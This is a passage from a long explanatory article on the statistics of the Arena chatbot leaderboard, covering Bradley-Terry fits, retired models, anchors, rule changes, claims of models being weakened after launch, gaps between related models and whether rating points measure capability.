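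Prompt length can matter too. Avelar Menendez, Liu and Dai (2026), in *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification*, used about 55,000 Arena battles to estimate model scores that vary with prompt length. The estimated order of five models changed as prompts got longer, but there was too little data on long prompts to establish the order of several of them.

Members of the Arena team have used these differences to choose a model for each prompt. In *Prompt-to-Leaderboard*, Frick, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to predict a separate set of scores for each prompt. They used it to build a router, which sends each prompt to the model most likely to win. The router took first place on Arena in January 2025. *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) reports that adding prompts in a single language to real Arena data moved some models up by as many as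 15 places.

### Retiring one of four models

A changing mix matters more when models leave the site, because their old results stay in the fit. *The Leaderboard Illusion* illustrates this with a simulation of four models and two tasks. The authors chose the win rates themselves. The table gives the first model's share of wins, with ties counted as half:

| Pair | Task 1 | Task 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 45% | 60% |
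| A against C | 40% | 60% |
| A against D | 60% | 80% |
| B against C | 70% | 60% |
| B against D | 90% | 20% |
| C against D | 70% | 10% |

Model D is poor at task 1 but beats B and C easily at task 2. The first 1,000 battles are mostly on task 1, and the next 1,000 shift towards task 2. In one version all four models stay throughout, and in the other D is retired halfway.

The effect is easiest to calculate if the first half is entirely task 1, the second half is entirely task 2, and the battles are spread evenly over the available pairs. The Bradley-Terry fit then gives these scores, relative to the average of the four:

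| Model | All four stay | D retires halfway |
|---|---|---|
| A | +40 (1st) | +52 (2nd) |
| B | +31 (2nd) | +74 (1st) |
| C | −44 (4th) | +6 (3rd) |
| D | −26 (3rd) | −132 (4th) |

The paper's own simulation shifts the ranks in the same directions, with A and D too low and B and C too high. D drops to last place because it is retired before the battles on task 2, the task it is good at. B's score still reflects beating D 90% of the time on task 1, but not the task 2 battles, in which it would have lost to D 80% of the time. Without D's battles, A and B would have equal scores, so B's whole lead over A comes from old results against a retired model. On task 2, which visitors are asking about by then, A beats both B and C.

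The simulation proves that this can happen, but its numbers are extreme. B's win rate against D falls from 90% to 20%, which is a swing of more than 600 rating points. Real models' win rates will usually vary much less between tasks. The paper did not measure how far retirements had moved actual Arena scores.

Retirement was common. Of 243 public models, 205 were almost inactive in March and April 2025, including 80% of the proprietary models and nearly 90% of the open ones. In its reply, Arena promised to mark retired models clearly but did not discuss the simulation.

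### When the comparisons no longer connect

If enough models retire, the remaining models could split into groups that have never faced each other. Each group's scores would then have their own zero point, but the software may still rank all the models together. Suppose A and B have faced only each other, and so have C and D. A fit that starts every model at zero gives both pairs the same average score, so the better model of a weak pair can score the same as the better model of a strong pair.

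Having few votes between two groups of models is nearly as bad as having none. If only 100 decisive votes between evenly matched models connect two large groups, the estimated gap between the groups has a standard error of about 35 points. Millions of votes within each group would not reduce this error, which would shift every model in one group relative to every model in the other.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* tested how restricting the pairings affects the ranking, using seven simulated models and 2,000 battles. When any two models could be paired, the fitted ranking matched their true order. When the restrictions split the models into groups with no battles between them, the ranking put four of the seven in the wrong places.

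Arena's real data were far better connected, at least within the periods that outsiders can check. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, analysed the same public log as Chen and colleagues. It covers 129 models, and 2,650 pairs of them had at least 50 decisive votes, an average of about 41 such opponents per model. Some models also stayed long enough to link older and newer ones. One version of GPT-4 took part from June 2023 to August 2024.

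Bakshi and colleagues also checked whether shared opponents give the right answer. For each pair of models, they compared the result of direct battles with the result implied by battles against common opponents. For models from different companies, a gap of 100 points through common opponents corresponded to a direct gap of 99 points on average. Indirect comparisons were therefore neither too large nor too small overall. (For related models, direct gaps were 10% to 28% larger than implied.)

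Predictions can be accurate on average and still be wrong for individual pairs. In the same log, the variance of pair results around the Bradley-Terry predictions was 1.7 times what chance alone would produce, compared with 1.1 times in the smaller 2025 data. Differences between prompts could account for some of the excess. The check covers only models that shared opponents within 16 months, so it doesn't test a chain of comparisons from 2023 to 2026.

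Arena could test the longer chain by bringing back a few retired models with open weights and comparing their new results with the results expected from their old scores. LMSYS did something similar in 2023 when it put the March version of GPT-4 back online.

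## What happens to old scores when the rules or the models change?

A retired model receives no new votes, but its score can still change because every leaderboard update refits all the scores. Similarly, a statistics office revises its first estimate of a quarter's growth when late data arrive or its methods change. Economists call each published version a vintage. Arena's leaderboard also has vintages, so the score it lists today for a model from 2024 may differ from the one it listed in 2024.

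Refitting the same votes can change scores slightly. *Diference in Elo between HF Leaderboard and Colab Notebook*, by eduagarcia, reports that the organisers' public code did not quite reproduce the leaderboard of 29 March 2024. The code and the 511,252 battles were the same, but the software had stopped searching a little too early. With a stricter stopping rule, Claude 3 Opus scored 1254.40 instead of 1254.64, and no listed score moved by as much as half a point. Larger revisions mostly come from a new zero point, a new rule for selecting or weighting votes, or new votes or opponents.

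### When the zero point moves

Changing the zero point shifts every score by the same amount, so the gaps between models stay the same. Researchers pick whichever anchor suits them. Chen and colleagues set OpenAI's gpt-4-0613 to 1000, while Huang and colleagues, who studied the effect of dropping a few votes, set Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct to 0 instead of Arena's 1114. Arena calls its conversion to chess-like numbers "purely cosmetic". That is true for predicted win rates, which the conversion doesn't change, but a change in the constant would look like progress or decline to anyone who follows a single model's score.

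Not every public table seems to have used the 1114 anchor. Cherry Studio's copy of the leaderboard from 12 June 2025 has no Mistral model at 1114. The copy leaves out the models' names, but the row that best fits Mixtral-8x7B has 1128 points and an interval of +3/−2. A model whose score was fixed would have no interval. If that row is Mixtral, every score in the table is 14 points higher than it would be with the 1114 anchor.

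*Pretraining on the Test Set Is No Longer All You Need* (2025) gives an example from outside Arena, in which models debated and GPT-4o judged the debates. When the researchers added a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to a set of eleven models and refitted the Bradley-Terry scores, Mixtral 8×22B rose from 1308 to 1331 and Mixtral 8×7B from 1325 to 1349. The paper treats such shifts as a weakness of Bradley-Terry scores compared with TrueSkill, another rating system. But the gap between the two Mixtral models barely changed, from 17 points to 18. Centring the scores on their average would raise both models by about this much if the new model was about 280 points weaker than the average of the other eleven.

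### Does a stronger newcomer lower the others?

Suppose that model A is the anchor, fixed at 1000, and that model B beats it in 64% of battles. B's score is then 1100. Now a third model, C, joins, and each pair has the same number of battles. The Bradley-Terry fit gives these scores:

| Results of the newcomer C | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before C joins | 1000 | 1100 | – |
| C beats A 76% of the time and B 64% | 1000 | 1100 | 1200 |
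| C beats A 64% of the time and B 76% | 1000 | 1040 | 1167 |
| C beats A 76% of the time and draws level with B | 1000 | 1133 | 1162 |

If C beats B in 64% of their battles and beats A in 76%, B's score doesn't change. B now loses more often, but the fit accounts for C's greater strength. B's score falls only if B does worse against C than C's other results imply, and it rises if B does better than that, even though a stronger model has joined.

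This result depends on the anchor. On a scale that keeps the average at 1000, A and B would start at 950 and 1050. If C then joined and beat A in 76% of battles and B in 64%, A, B and C would score 900, 1000 and 1100. A and B would each lose 50 points without having changed.

In *RSI Arena*, the experiment in which AI agents trained assistants, Huang and colleagues centred the scores on the average of all the models in each round. NVIDIA's assistant took part unchanged in both rounds, yet its style-controlled score fell from about 1,095 to about 1,060. The score measured its lead over the average, and eight of the ten competing models had narrowed the gap after further training. The researchers therefore tracked how far each model was from NVIDIA's assistant, rather than each model's score.

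Real votes never fit the formula exactly, so adding a new model usually moves other scores a little, even with a fixed anchor. A company's own new release can cause such a shift. Bakshi and colleagues found that votes between two versions of the same model were 1.37 times as decisive as the Bradley-Terry model predicts. If a new version leads the old one by 50 points when both face outside opponents, their direct battles would imply a gap of about 69 points. If those direct battles made up a twentieth of the old version's record, they would lower its score by roughly one point, which is too little to explain a visible decline.

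### The argument over falling scores

In May 2026 the developer mayerwin published *Arena AI Model ELO History*, a chart of Arena scores over time, as evidence that AI companies quietly make their models worse after launch. Mayerwin promised that the page would expose "hidden nerfing, censorship, and quantization". ("Nerfing" is gamers' slang for weakening something, and quantization stores a model's numbers less precisely to save computing costs.) The chart has one curve for each company, which follows its highest-rated flagship model at each date. Many of the curves slope downward between releases.

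When mayerwin posted the chart on the forum Hacker News, several commenters said the slopes were an artefact. One wrote that new models are better on average, so every existing model was mathematically guaranteed to lose points. Another said Elo scores don't work like that and pointed out that the other curves on the chart did not drop when Gemini 2.5 Pro appeared in June 2025. A third said it depended on the anchor.

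The third commenter was right. The guarantee holds for a scale centred on the average and for online Elo ratings in which a newcomer takes its points from the others, but not for a fit with a fixed anchor. The chart's author accepted that relative scores were a limitation and called them the "least imperfect proxy" available.

The chart's design also makes declines more likely. A company's curve follows its best-scoring flagship, which favours lucky scores, as does private testing before release. Arena itself argued that such luck fades as new votes arrive. An unchanged model could therefore lose several points in the weeks after its launch, even if the scale's zero point never moved.

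An OpenAI employee replied in the discussion that the company does not switch to more heavily compressed models when demand is high or at certain times of day. Arena's scores can neither confirm nor refute this. They are no more informative about ChatGPT and other consumer apps, because Arena mostly tests models through companies' developer interfaces.

Open-weight models would make a useful comparison, since nobody can alter published weights. If their scores fall as much as those of hosted models, the cause is more likely to be the leaderboard than the companies. One commenter saw no downward trend for the Chinese companies or Mistral, but another did. Even if the scores of hosted models clearly fell more, that wouldn't prove the companies had altered them, because companies that test more variants in private would also see larger declines as the luck in their early scores averaged out.

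A better test would use the individual battles. One commenter suggested comparing a model's early and late results against the same opponents, ignoring new entrants. If the opponents are frozen and the model's win rate against them falls, either the model or the mix of voters and prompts has changed. Comparing the model with frozen models that faced the same opponents at the same time would help show which.

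Companies sometimes replace a model with one that visitors like less. In December 2023, after more than 5,000 votes, LMSYS reported a "strange performance drop" for gpt-3.5-turbo-1106, then the newest version of the model behind the free ChatGPT. The two earlier versions had scored 1106 and 1112. LMSYS listed each dated version separately, so the drop appeared as a new, lower entry. If the versions had shared a name, it would have looked as if one model had got worse.

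### Rule changes since July 2025

Arena's changelog starts on 14 July 2025, so it doesn't cover the switch to the Bradley-Terry fit in December 2023. It also doesn't cover the switch to style control as the default view in May 2025, the same month LMArena relaunched the site with a new interface. A series of headline scores that spans May 2025 combines two different measures, unless its author uses scores with style control, or scores without it, throughout.

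Since then, Arena has recorded these changes to the way it selects, filters or weights votes:

| Date | Change | Size that Arena published |
|---|---|---|
| 14 July 2025 | Stronger filters for repeated prompts and for attempts to identify a model | About 10% and under 4% of votes; no score changes |
| 23 July 2025 | New weights in favour of rare pairings | Wider intervals; no score changes |
| 8 September 2025 | Filter for image requests sent to text models | None |
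| 17 September 2025 | Filter for voters with anomalous patterns | None |
| 4 October 2025 | Removal of battles between a model and itself | "Very rarely" occurs |
| 13 January 2026 | Rebuilt data pipeline that applies filters more consistently | "Minimal" changes in rank, larger score changes where votes are few |
| 12 May 2026 | Votes from direct chats, with corrections for two biases | Scores may "shift slightly" |
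| 12 July 2026 | Only votes from 1 July onwards for Claude Fable 5, except on the Text leaderboard | None |

Not one of these entries says by how many points a typical model moved, but simple arithmetic gives an idea of what is possible.

The filter for repeated prompts keeps only a limited number of battles for each of the most frequent 0.5% of prompts. Removing a random 10% of a model's 10,000 votes would typically move its score by about one point. But frequent prompts, such as greetings and riddles, are not a random sample. If a model scored 50 points higher on them than on everything else, removing a tenth of its votes, all from these prompts, would lower its score by about five points.

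The new weights of 23 July most affect models whose results vary widely between opponents. If a model does unusually well against a rarely drawn opponent, those wins count more under the new weights and its score rises.

Random votes pull scores closer together, so filtering out careless voters spreads the scores apart again. If 5% of votes had been random and the September 2025 filter removed them all, a leader 400 points above the anchor would gain roughly 20 points without having improved. The changelog doesn't give the share of votes that the filter removed, so the real effect could be much smaller.

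Other updates changed what readers saw but not the scores. On 5 August 2025, Arena began including battles against unlisted models in each model's vote count. Arena had always used those battles to calculate scores, so the counts rose without any new votes. Later, Arena replaced tied ranks with a raw rank and a rank spread. Four models shared third place in the table from 12 June 2025, but today each would have its own rank. The change therefore also affects counts of how many models have been "number one".

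The July 2026 restriction applied to only one model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which Arena had added to its leaderboards between 10 and 15 June. On 12 July Arena replaced the model's scores for code, images, documents and web search with scores based only on votes cast since 1 July. Arena gave no reason in its changelog. One possible reason is that Anthropic changed the version it served to Arena. The restriction didn't cover the Text leaderboard, so it can't explain a change in the model's Text score.

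Rule changes can matter far more on other leaderboards. The blogger datamager found that the top score on an index by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, fell from 69 in August 2025 to 61 about a year later, although the best models had improved. The company had added harder tests. A single version change lowered its published scores by 30% on average and by at most 50%.

### Two biases in votes from direct chats

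The May 2026 update changed both the votes and the formula. In a battle inserted into an ordinary chat, the site brings in two models after the visitor has already been talking to another. Besides the preference for the answer on the left, Arena found that these visitors favoured a model from the company whose model had written the earlier answers.

Arena corrected for both by adding terms to the fit. Leaving out style, the formula is roughly

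log-odds that A wins = *a* − *b* + δ*D* + η*S*

A is the model on the left. *D* is 1 in a battle inserted into a chat and 0 in an ordinary one, so δ measures the advantage of being on the left. *S* is 1 if only A comes from the same company as the earlier answers, −1 if only B does, and 0 otherwise. The fit estimates δ and η together with the models' strengths.

The correction for position probably changes scores very little, because each model is on the left about half the time. The same-company advantage doesn't cancel out, because it depends on which models people choose for their chats. A company with many direct users would supply more of the earlier answers, so its models would benefit more often. If η were 0.2, the advantage would be worth 35 points in each battle where it applied. A model that got a tenth of its votes from these battles would gain about 3.5 points without the correction.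 Arena has not published either coefficient.

Some of this advantage may be deserved. A model may be better at continuing a conversation that a related model began, for instance because both use the same layout and terms. The correction removes that benefit along with any effect of the visitor's habit or loyalty.

The new votes also contain no ties, which widens the gaps between scores, and the added terms don't correct for this. If visitors who choose an answer prefer A to B two to one, and a quarter of ordinary votes are ties, A leads by 89 points. If a third of all votes then come from direct chats, the lead grows to 99.

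Arena planned to gradually add the direct-chat votes cast between March and May over the month after the rule change. A score could therefore drift in early June because of votes cast in March. The argument about falling scores took place in the same month as the rule change, so a chart of published scores from those weeks could also include some of this drift.

### Following Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro shows how hard it is to explain a change in a single score. When Google announced an upgraded preview in June 2025, it reported an Arena score of 1470, up 24 points from the May version. In November, Arena listed Gemini 2.5 Pro at about 1452, an apparent decline of about 18 points in five months.

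The model was probably the same. Google said that the June preview would become the stable version within a couple of weeks. The example output of LMArena's ranking package lists the March and May previews separately from "gemini-2.5-pro", but has no separate entry for the June preview in its top ten. Still, Google hosts the model and could have changed it without changing the name.

The score rose at first. Cherry Studio's copy from 12 June lists the leading Google model at 1478, with an interval of +6/−7 after 7,343 votes. That score differs from November's by 26 points, about eight times the June standard error, so chance in the early votes can't explain the difference.

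Much of the 18-point drop probably arose because the two figures measure different things. The June copy puts the next Google model at 1446, exactly 24 points below the announced 1470, so Google seems to have taken its figure from the same kind of table. The scores in that table have no style control, which appears only as a separate column of ranks. By November, style control had been the default view for months. Since June, Arena had also introduced two prompt filters, new weights, and filters for image requests and anomalous voters. New votes may also have removed some early luck. Nobody has published the size of any of these effects, so the 18 points can't be divided among them, and the drop is not evidence that Google made the model worse.

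Mixing leaderboards is an easy mistake that makes the comparison even less reliable. On LMArena's category pages, one model had 1462 points on 20 October 2025, 1454 on 1 November and 1464 on 7 November. These scores come from different selections of prompts, with between 3,158 and 23,346 votes for the model. Listed by date, they would look like a decline followed by a recovery.

A model's lead over a dated version of a rival is more informative than its score because the lead doesn't depend on the anchor. In LMArena's example, which uses votes from April to July 2025 without style control, Gemini 2.5 Pro led OpenAI's chatgpt-4o-latest-20250326 by 46 points. In the category table from 20 October, the lead was 14 points. A new anchor can't have caused that difference, but the change of category and style control could have. A fair comparison would take both models' scores from the overall Text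 leaderboard, with the same style setting on both dates.

### Rebuilding old leaderboards

Such comparisons became easier in 2026, when Arena released the history of its published leaderboards as a public dataset. Each entry has a publication date, and the Text leaderboard is available with and without style control. For each type of leaderboard, one part of the dataset holds the latest snapshot and another holds every snapshot.

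The dataset has had gaps. andreferretti, in *Text style control is out of sync*, reported that Gemini 3.5 Flash was in the top ten on Arena's website but missing from the data. An Arena employee updated the file by hand and promised to look into the automatic updates. Independent copies provide a check:

- mathewhe, in *chatbot-arena-elo*, saved the table about once a week or two between late December 2024 and early February 2025.
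- Wu Long, in *I Built an Auto-Updating Archive of Every AI Arena Leaderboard*, describes a collection of daily copies from 2026, with scores, intervals and vote counts.
- The organisers' own result files from the early years carry dates in their names, such as the file behind the leaderboard of 29 March 2024.

Model names change, so a program that matches models by name across different versions of a leaderboard can get their histories wrong. In December 2025 Arena renamed grok-4-fast to grok-4-fast-chat, and such a program would split that model's history in two. In March 2026, on an image-editing leaderboard, Arena gave an older version of grok-imagine-image a dated name and gave the plain name to the newest version. The program would then join two different models into one history.

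The leaderboard from a model's launch week shows what people believed about the model at the time. To compare models released years apart, it is better to take all the scores from one recent leaderboard, which applies the same rules to every vote that Arena still counts. A series that takes each new leader's score from its own launch week mixes the models' progress with the effects of every rule change in between.

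Another option is to freeze old scores and fit only the new models to them. Datamager's index does this for benchmark results, so adding a test doesn't change past scores. The drawback is that early mistakes become permanent. If Arena had frozen its scores, a model that scored too high at launch by luck would have kept that score, and part of the error would have carried over into the score of every later model compared with that model.

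None of these archives contains the votes used to compute each published set of scores. Researchers can see that a score changed and whether all the others moved with it, but to separate the effect of a new filter from the effect of new votes, they would have to fit the same battles under the old and new rules. Arena could do this each time it changes a rule, by publishing both sets of scores for the same day.

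## Does a gap of 50 points always mean the same thing?

A 50-point lead predicts the same odds anywhere on the scale, about four to three, or an expected win rate of 57%. But the predicted odds are wrong for some pairs of models, and equal odds of being preferred don't imply equal differences in capability. Readers would therefore still have to interpret the gap even if Arena published both sets of scores and they could allow for every rule change.

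### Large improvements that earn few points

Visitors can reward only the differences they notice. When one answer to a mathematics problem was right and the other wrong, the visitors in Jung and colleagues' data picked the right one 74% of the time. Suppose they also split evenly when both answers are right or both are wrong. If the old model solves a share *p* of the problems and the new model a share *q*, then

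new model's win rate = 0.5 + 0.24 × (*q* − *p*)

The 0.24 is the rate at which visitors find the right answer minus the rate for a coin toss (0.74 − 0.5). The table converts these win rates into points and adds a column for more careful visitors, who find the right answer 90% of the time.

| Old model solves | New model solves | Lead if visitors spot 74% | Lead if visitors spot 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
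| 50% | 60% | 17 points | 28 points |
| 50% | 90% | 68 points | 115 points |
| 95% | 99% | 7 points | 11 points |
| 0% | 100% | 182 points | 382 points |

Raising accuracy from 50% to 90% and raising it from 95% to 99% both remove four fifths of the errors, but the first adds ten times as many points. That may be fair for somebody who asks a chatbot occasional questions, because four more right answers in a hundred hardly matter to them. A company that lets a model work unsupervised might pay more for the second improvement. If visitors miss the right answer a quarter of the time, even a perfect model would lead a hopeless one by only 182 points.

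The lead also depends on what share of prompts are hard enough to separate the models. Suppose model A wins 80% of its battles with B on hard prompts, a lead of 241 points, and 50% on easy ones. If 20% of all prompts are hard, A wins 56% overall and leads by 42 points. If 30% are hard, A leads by 63 points.

Mixing easy and hard prompts also stops gaps from adding up. Suppose three models are equally good on the easy half of the prompts, but on the hard half A leads B by 400 points and B leads C by 400. Over all prompts, A then beats B 70% of the time, a gap of 151 points, and B beats C by the same margin. With one score per model, A should be 302 points above C. But A beats C only 75% of the time, a gap of 186 points, because it still wins just half of the easy battles. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) shows more generally that when performance differs by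 category, there may be no set of single scores that reproduces the overall win rates.

Zilinskas and colleagues warn against reading even a style-controlled score as pure skill.

### Do expert prompts separate models more?

The organisers have twice tried to pick out the prompts that separate models best. *Introducing Hard Prompts Category in Chatbot Arena* (Li, Chiang and Dunlap, 2024) announced a ranking based on visitors' more complex and demanding prompts. By November 2025 that category included about a third of all prompts, and Arena added a stricter one, called Expert, that included 5.5%. Expert selects prompts for their specificity and the depth of reasoning they need, and Arena reported "sharper separations between models".

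LMArena's *Studying the Frontier* compares general and expert scores for 139 models, using data from 1 December 2025 with style control. On general prompts, xAI's Grok 4.1 scored 1465 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored 1460. On expert prompts, Opus scored 1545 and Grok 1440. Opus's expected win rate against Grok was therefore 49% on general prompts and 65% on expert prompts.

Grok lost its small lead on the expert prompts, so these harder prompts must do more than stretch the scale. Stretching alone would have widened every gap by the same factor and kept Grok ahead. The expert prompts must also test different qualities, or come from people who want different things. Other results look more like stretching, which should lower the scores of weak models and raise those of strong ones. Google's small open Gemma models scored 33 to 70 points lower on expert prompts than on general ones, and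 OpenAI's GPT-4 family scored 13 to 39 points lower, while OpenAI's GPT-5 models and its o3 and o4 reasoning models scored 14 to 35 points higher. Models that reason before answering gained a median of 15 points, and the others lost a median of 9.

Some of these differences will be due to chance. Opus 4.5 joined the Text leaderboard only five days before the date of the data. If it had 3,000 votes by then, about 165 came from expert prompts, which gives its expert score a standard error of 27 points. Its gain of 85 points was the largest of the 139, so chance has probably inflated it. The reversal against Grok is probably real, since the gap moved by 110 points. But LMArena found that Opus gained about 33 points more without reasoning than with it, and chance could easily explain that difference.

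People who write expert prompts probably also judge the answers more carefully, since they know the subject. The first table shows how much this could matter, as the same improvement in accuracy adds 68 points with one group of visitors and 115 with the other.

### Gaps between relatives

In the example with three models, the direct gap was smaller than the scores implied, but between related models it is larger. Meta's Llama 3 70B beat the smaller Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of their 7,797 decisive votes, while their results against other models implied only 60.3%. Those win rates correspond to gaps of about 105 and 73 points, respectively. With so many votes, the direct gap has a standard error of only about four points.

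Bakshi and colleagues looked for this pattern in 1.14 million decisive votes from 2023 and 2024. They sorted pairs of models by how closely they were related before looking at the votes, and added a multiplier *k* to the usual formula:

log-odds that A wins = *k* × (*a* − *b*)

*k* is 1 by definition for unrelated models. A larger *k* means the votes are more lopsided than the scores imply. The last two columns below apply each multiplier to a 50-point gap.

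| Relationship | *k* | 95% interval | Direct gap | Stronger model wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 1 | – | 50 points | 57.1% |
| Same lab, different generation | 1.12 | 1.01–1.19 | 56 points | 58.0% |
| Different sizes of one generation | 1.26 | 1.14–1.34 | 63 points | 59.0% |
| Versions of one model | 1.37 | 1.20–1.76 | 69 points | 59.7% |

A model of choice that the psychologist L. L. Thurstone published in 1927 offers an explanation. Treat the appeal of an answer as the sum of two parts:

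appeal = model's average appeal + noise

The noise covers whatever makes this answer more or less attractive than the model's usual ones, such as a prompt that suits it or a visitor who dislikes its manner. Suppose the noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ for every model, and the noise of two models has a correlation of ρ. The difference between their noise then has a standard deviation of

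σ × √(2 × (1 − ρ))

Suppose each model's appeal varies from vote to vote with standard deviation σ, and the correlation between two models' variations is ρ. The difference in their appeal then has a standard deviation of 1.41σ if ρ is 0, but only 1.03σ if ρ is 0.47. With the higher correlation, the same lead in average appeal is 1.37 times as large compared with the noise, so the better model wins more reliably. Two versions of a model may be correlated because both are long-winded, for example. A visitor who hates that will mark both down, and the vote will depend on something else. Against a terse rival, the long-windedness could decide the vote.

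On this reading, the multipliers for versions, sizes and labs correspond to noise correlations of about 0.47, 0.37 and 0.20. If unrelated models have a correlation of 0.3, which is plausible because they learn from similar data, these correlations rise to 0.63, 0.56 and 0.44. A 50-point gap in direct battles between two versions then reflects a difference in average appeal that would produce a gap of only about 36 points between unrelated models.

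The votes fit this account but don't prove it. Visitors may simply compare near-copies on the few details in which they differ. In the smaller set of votes from 2025, similar wording predicted lopsided votes so well that knowing the models' family added almost nothing. In the 2024 data with full answers, family still helped predict lopsided votes after Bakshi and colleagues accounted for wording and formatting. In both years, similar meaning predicted them less well than similar wording did.

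### How solid are the multipliers?

The treatment of ties matters most. Visitors voted "tie" or "both are bad" in 44% of battles between versions of one model, compared with 35% between unrelated models. So near-copies tie more often, but when visitors do choose, they agree more on the winner. Arena's default of half a win for each side mixes these two effects and hides much of the second, as a selection of the checks shows:

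| Check on the 2023–2024 votes | Versions | Sizes | Same lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main result, without ties | 1.37 | 1.26 | 1.12 |
| Ties as half wins | 1.19 | 1.10 | 1.06 |
| Only pairs with at least 200 votes | 1.44 | 1.26 | 1.13 |
| Programming prompts only | 1.32 | 1.12 | 1.08 |
| A separate score for every model each week | 1.36 | 1.23 | 1.13 |
| Without each model's first four weeks | 1.64 | 1.23 | 1.23 |
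| Prompts reweighted to match unrelated pairs | 1.37 | 1.25 | 1.13 |

The weekly scores are a useful check because a new version often meets its predecessor soon after launch, when the voters and opponents may differ from later ones. Timing doesn't seem to be the cause, since unrelated models that arrived within two weeks of each other had a multiplier of 0.99.

The 2025 votes, on newer models, gave estimates of 1.24, 1.15 and 1.17. Each is uncertain because there were only a thirteenth as many votes, but together they differ from 1 by more than chance would explain.

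In the larger dataset, the variation between pairs was 1.7 times what chance would produce. Bakshi and colleagues allowed for this by dividing their test statistic by 1.7, which reduced it from 178 to 104. The statistic would average about 3 if family made no difference, so the finding still holds. Arena's published intervals, however, might be too narrow. If the excess variation affects scores in the same way, standard errors should be about 1.3 times as large, and an interval of ±5 points would become ±6.5.

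The larger study still covers only 17 pairs of versions, from 12 model families. The multipliers may also be too large for newer models. Bakshi and colleagues calculated scores using only battles between unrelated models, then found the multiplier that best fitted battles between related ones. It was about 1.1, both for newer models in the 2024 data and for models from 2025. Applying the old multipliers to new releases did not clearly improve predicted win rates.

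All this hardly matters for the ranking. About 89% of the votes are between unrelated models, so correcting the rest moved scores by 2.2 points on average and no score by more than 8. The old and new rankings had a correlation of 0.9999, and no two related models changed places. A correction based on the similarity of answers moved some scores by up to 21 points in the 2025 data, mostly for models whose writing differed from that of all the others.

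The problem matters more to a company that wants to know how often its new version will beat the old one, because the public scores make the two look too evenly matched. In simulations by Bakshi and colleagues, about 260 votes directly comparing the two models were enough to estimate the win rate to within three percentage points. Votes from matches against other opponents left an error of 2.5 points, however many there were.

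### Contests with known answers

To see how Arena points relate to ability, we still need a test on which ability is known. In *Correct Looks Better*, Remeli and Hardt (2026) built such tests from five benchmarks, whose questions range from school arithmetic to graduate-level science. They turned multiple-choice questions into open ones and collected answers from 10 to 27 models per benchmark. An AI judge then compared two answers at a time, without seeing the solution, and picked the one it rated more likely to be right. Remeli and Hardt fitted a Bradley-Terry model to these choices to score the models.

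With OpenAI's small gpt-oss-20b as the judge, the rank correlation between these scores and accuracy was above 0.9 on four of the five benchmarks, and 6% to 9% of the pairs of models on those four were in the wrong order. The exception was SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge on which the judge itself scored 4.9%. There, the comparisons put 20% of the pairs in the wrong order, compared with 38% when the same judge marked each answer right or wrong.

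This is a good result for pairwise comparisons, especially since both answers were right or both were wrong in about 58% of them. Even those comparisons carried some information, because less accurate models more often kept repeating themselves after their final answer and the judge marked them down. Remeli and Hardt confirmed this by adding repetition to one of the two answers in such pairs, which cut that answer's chance of winning from 65% to 29%. People might react differently from the judge. The questions also all had right answers, so the study can't show how well votes on poems or advice track quality.

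Nor does a high rank correlation show that equal gaps are equal steps. It depends only on the order, as five invented models illustrate:

| Model | Accuracy | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 1000 |
| B | 60% | 1010 |
| C | 70% | 1030 |
| D | 80% | 1070 |
| E | 90% | 1150 |

The rank correlation is a perfect 1, yet the same ten-point rise in accuracy adds 10 rating points at the bottom and 80 at the top. Even the linear correlation, which measures how closely the data fit a straight line, is 0.93. In the study it averaged 0.88 with this judge, so the rating gains from equal rises in accuracy could still differ eightfold.

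### Could any scale have equal steps?

On an interval scale, an extra unit always means the same amount, as an extra degree Celsius always means the same rise in temperature. Arena-type scores can be an interval scale for the chance of winning. That is nearly enough in chess, because being good at chess largely consists of beating people at it. But *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that no current measure of AI has equal steps in capability. Going from 50% to 60% accuracy, for example, need not be the same improvement as going from 89% to 99%.

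Most work isn't a contest, so equal gains in the odds of winning may not be equal gains in ability. Suppose a pupil's chance of outscoring a classmate in mathematics rises from 50% to 73% and then to 88%. The two steps are equal in log-odds, but the pupil's mathematical ability may not have grown by the same amount each time. Lewis makes the same objection to the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks, because its intervals depend on an assumed curve.

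The objection is to the size of the gaps, not the order of the models. If four models score 1200, 1300, 1400 and 1500, capability could rise by equal steps, by shrinking steps, or by doubling with each 100 points, which would make the last step four times the first. Any set of votes is compatible with all three possibilities, so collecting more votes can't show which is correct.

Nearby gaps can be roughly comparable even if distant ones are not, because a short enough piece of a curve is almost straight. This requires the same voters and prompts, and a curve with no sudden bend. If capability doubled every 100 points, for example, the step from 1450 to 1500 would be 11 times as large as the step from 1100 to 1150, but only 1.4 times as large as the step from 1400 to 1450. If a gap is also unusually large on several measures that work in different ways, it is less likely to be a quirk of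 one scale.

That second argument is weaker than it looks, because different measures can share a distortion. Companies and researchers design new tests around what current models can nearly do, and when reasoning models arrived, many of the new tests were about reasoning. Lewis compares measuring AI to early thermometry. Mercury and alcohol thermometers disagreed slightly, and physicists had to improve their theory and instruments over a long period before they had a true scale. Measures of AI disagree far more, and they have no fixed points, like the freezing and boiling points of water, to be checked against.

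A single number may not be the best way to judge how much better a new model is. The essay *ai benchmarking has a y axis problem* suggests tracking specific milestones, comparing sample outputs side by side, or looking at how much people use a model and what they will pay for it. Such evidence arrives later and is harder to collect, but a doubling of what customers pay is meaningful in a way that a 50-point Arena gap is not.

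## How fast has the top score risen, and which rises were called jumps?

Arena's top score rose by about 150 points in the year to March 2025, but by only about 25 between February and October 2026. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks and uses no votes, kept rising throughout. The best-known "jump" came in March 2025, when Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro took first place by about 40 points, equal to three months' rise at the earlier rate.

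### The series from 2023 to 2026

When Arena released its leaderboard history, it reported that the average score of the top five text models had risen from a little over 1,000 in May 2023 to nearly 1,500. Some of the early rise, including the rise in the top score, came from Arena adding a better model that already existed, not from progress. The first list, with Vicuna on top at 1169, did not include GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March. By July GPT-4 was in first place, according to *The Evolution of Global AI LM Rankings* (2026), the bank MUFG's record of Arena's top five each summer.

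The next table gives the leader's score on several dates, as published at the time.

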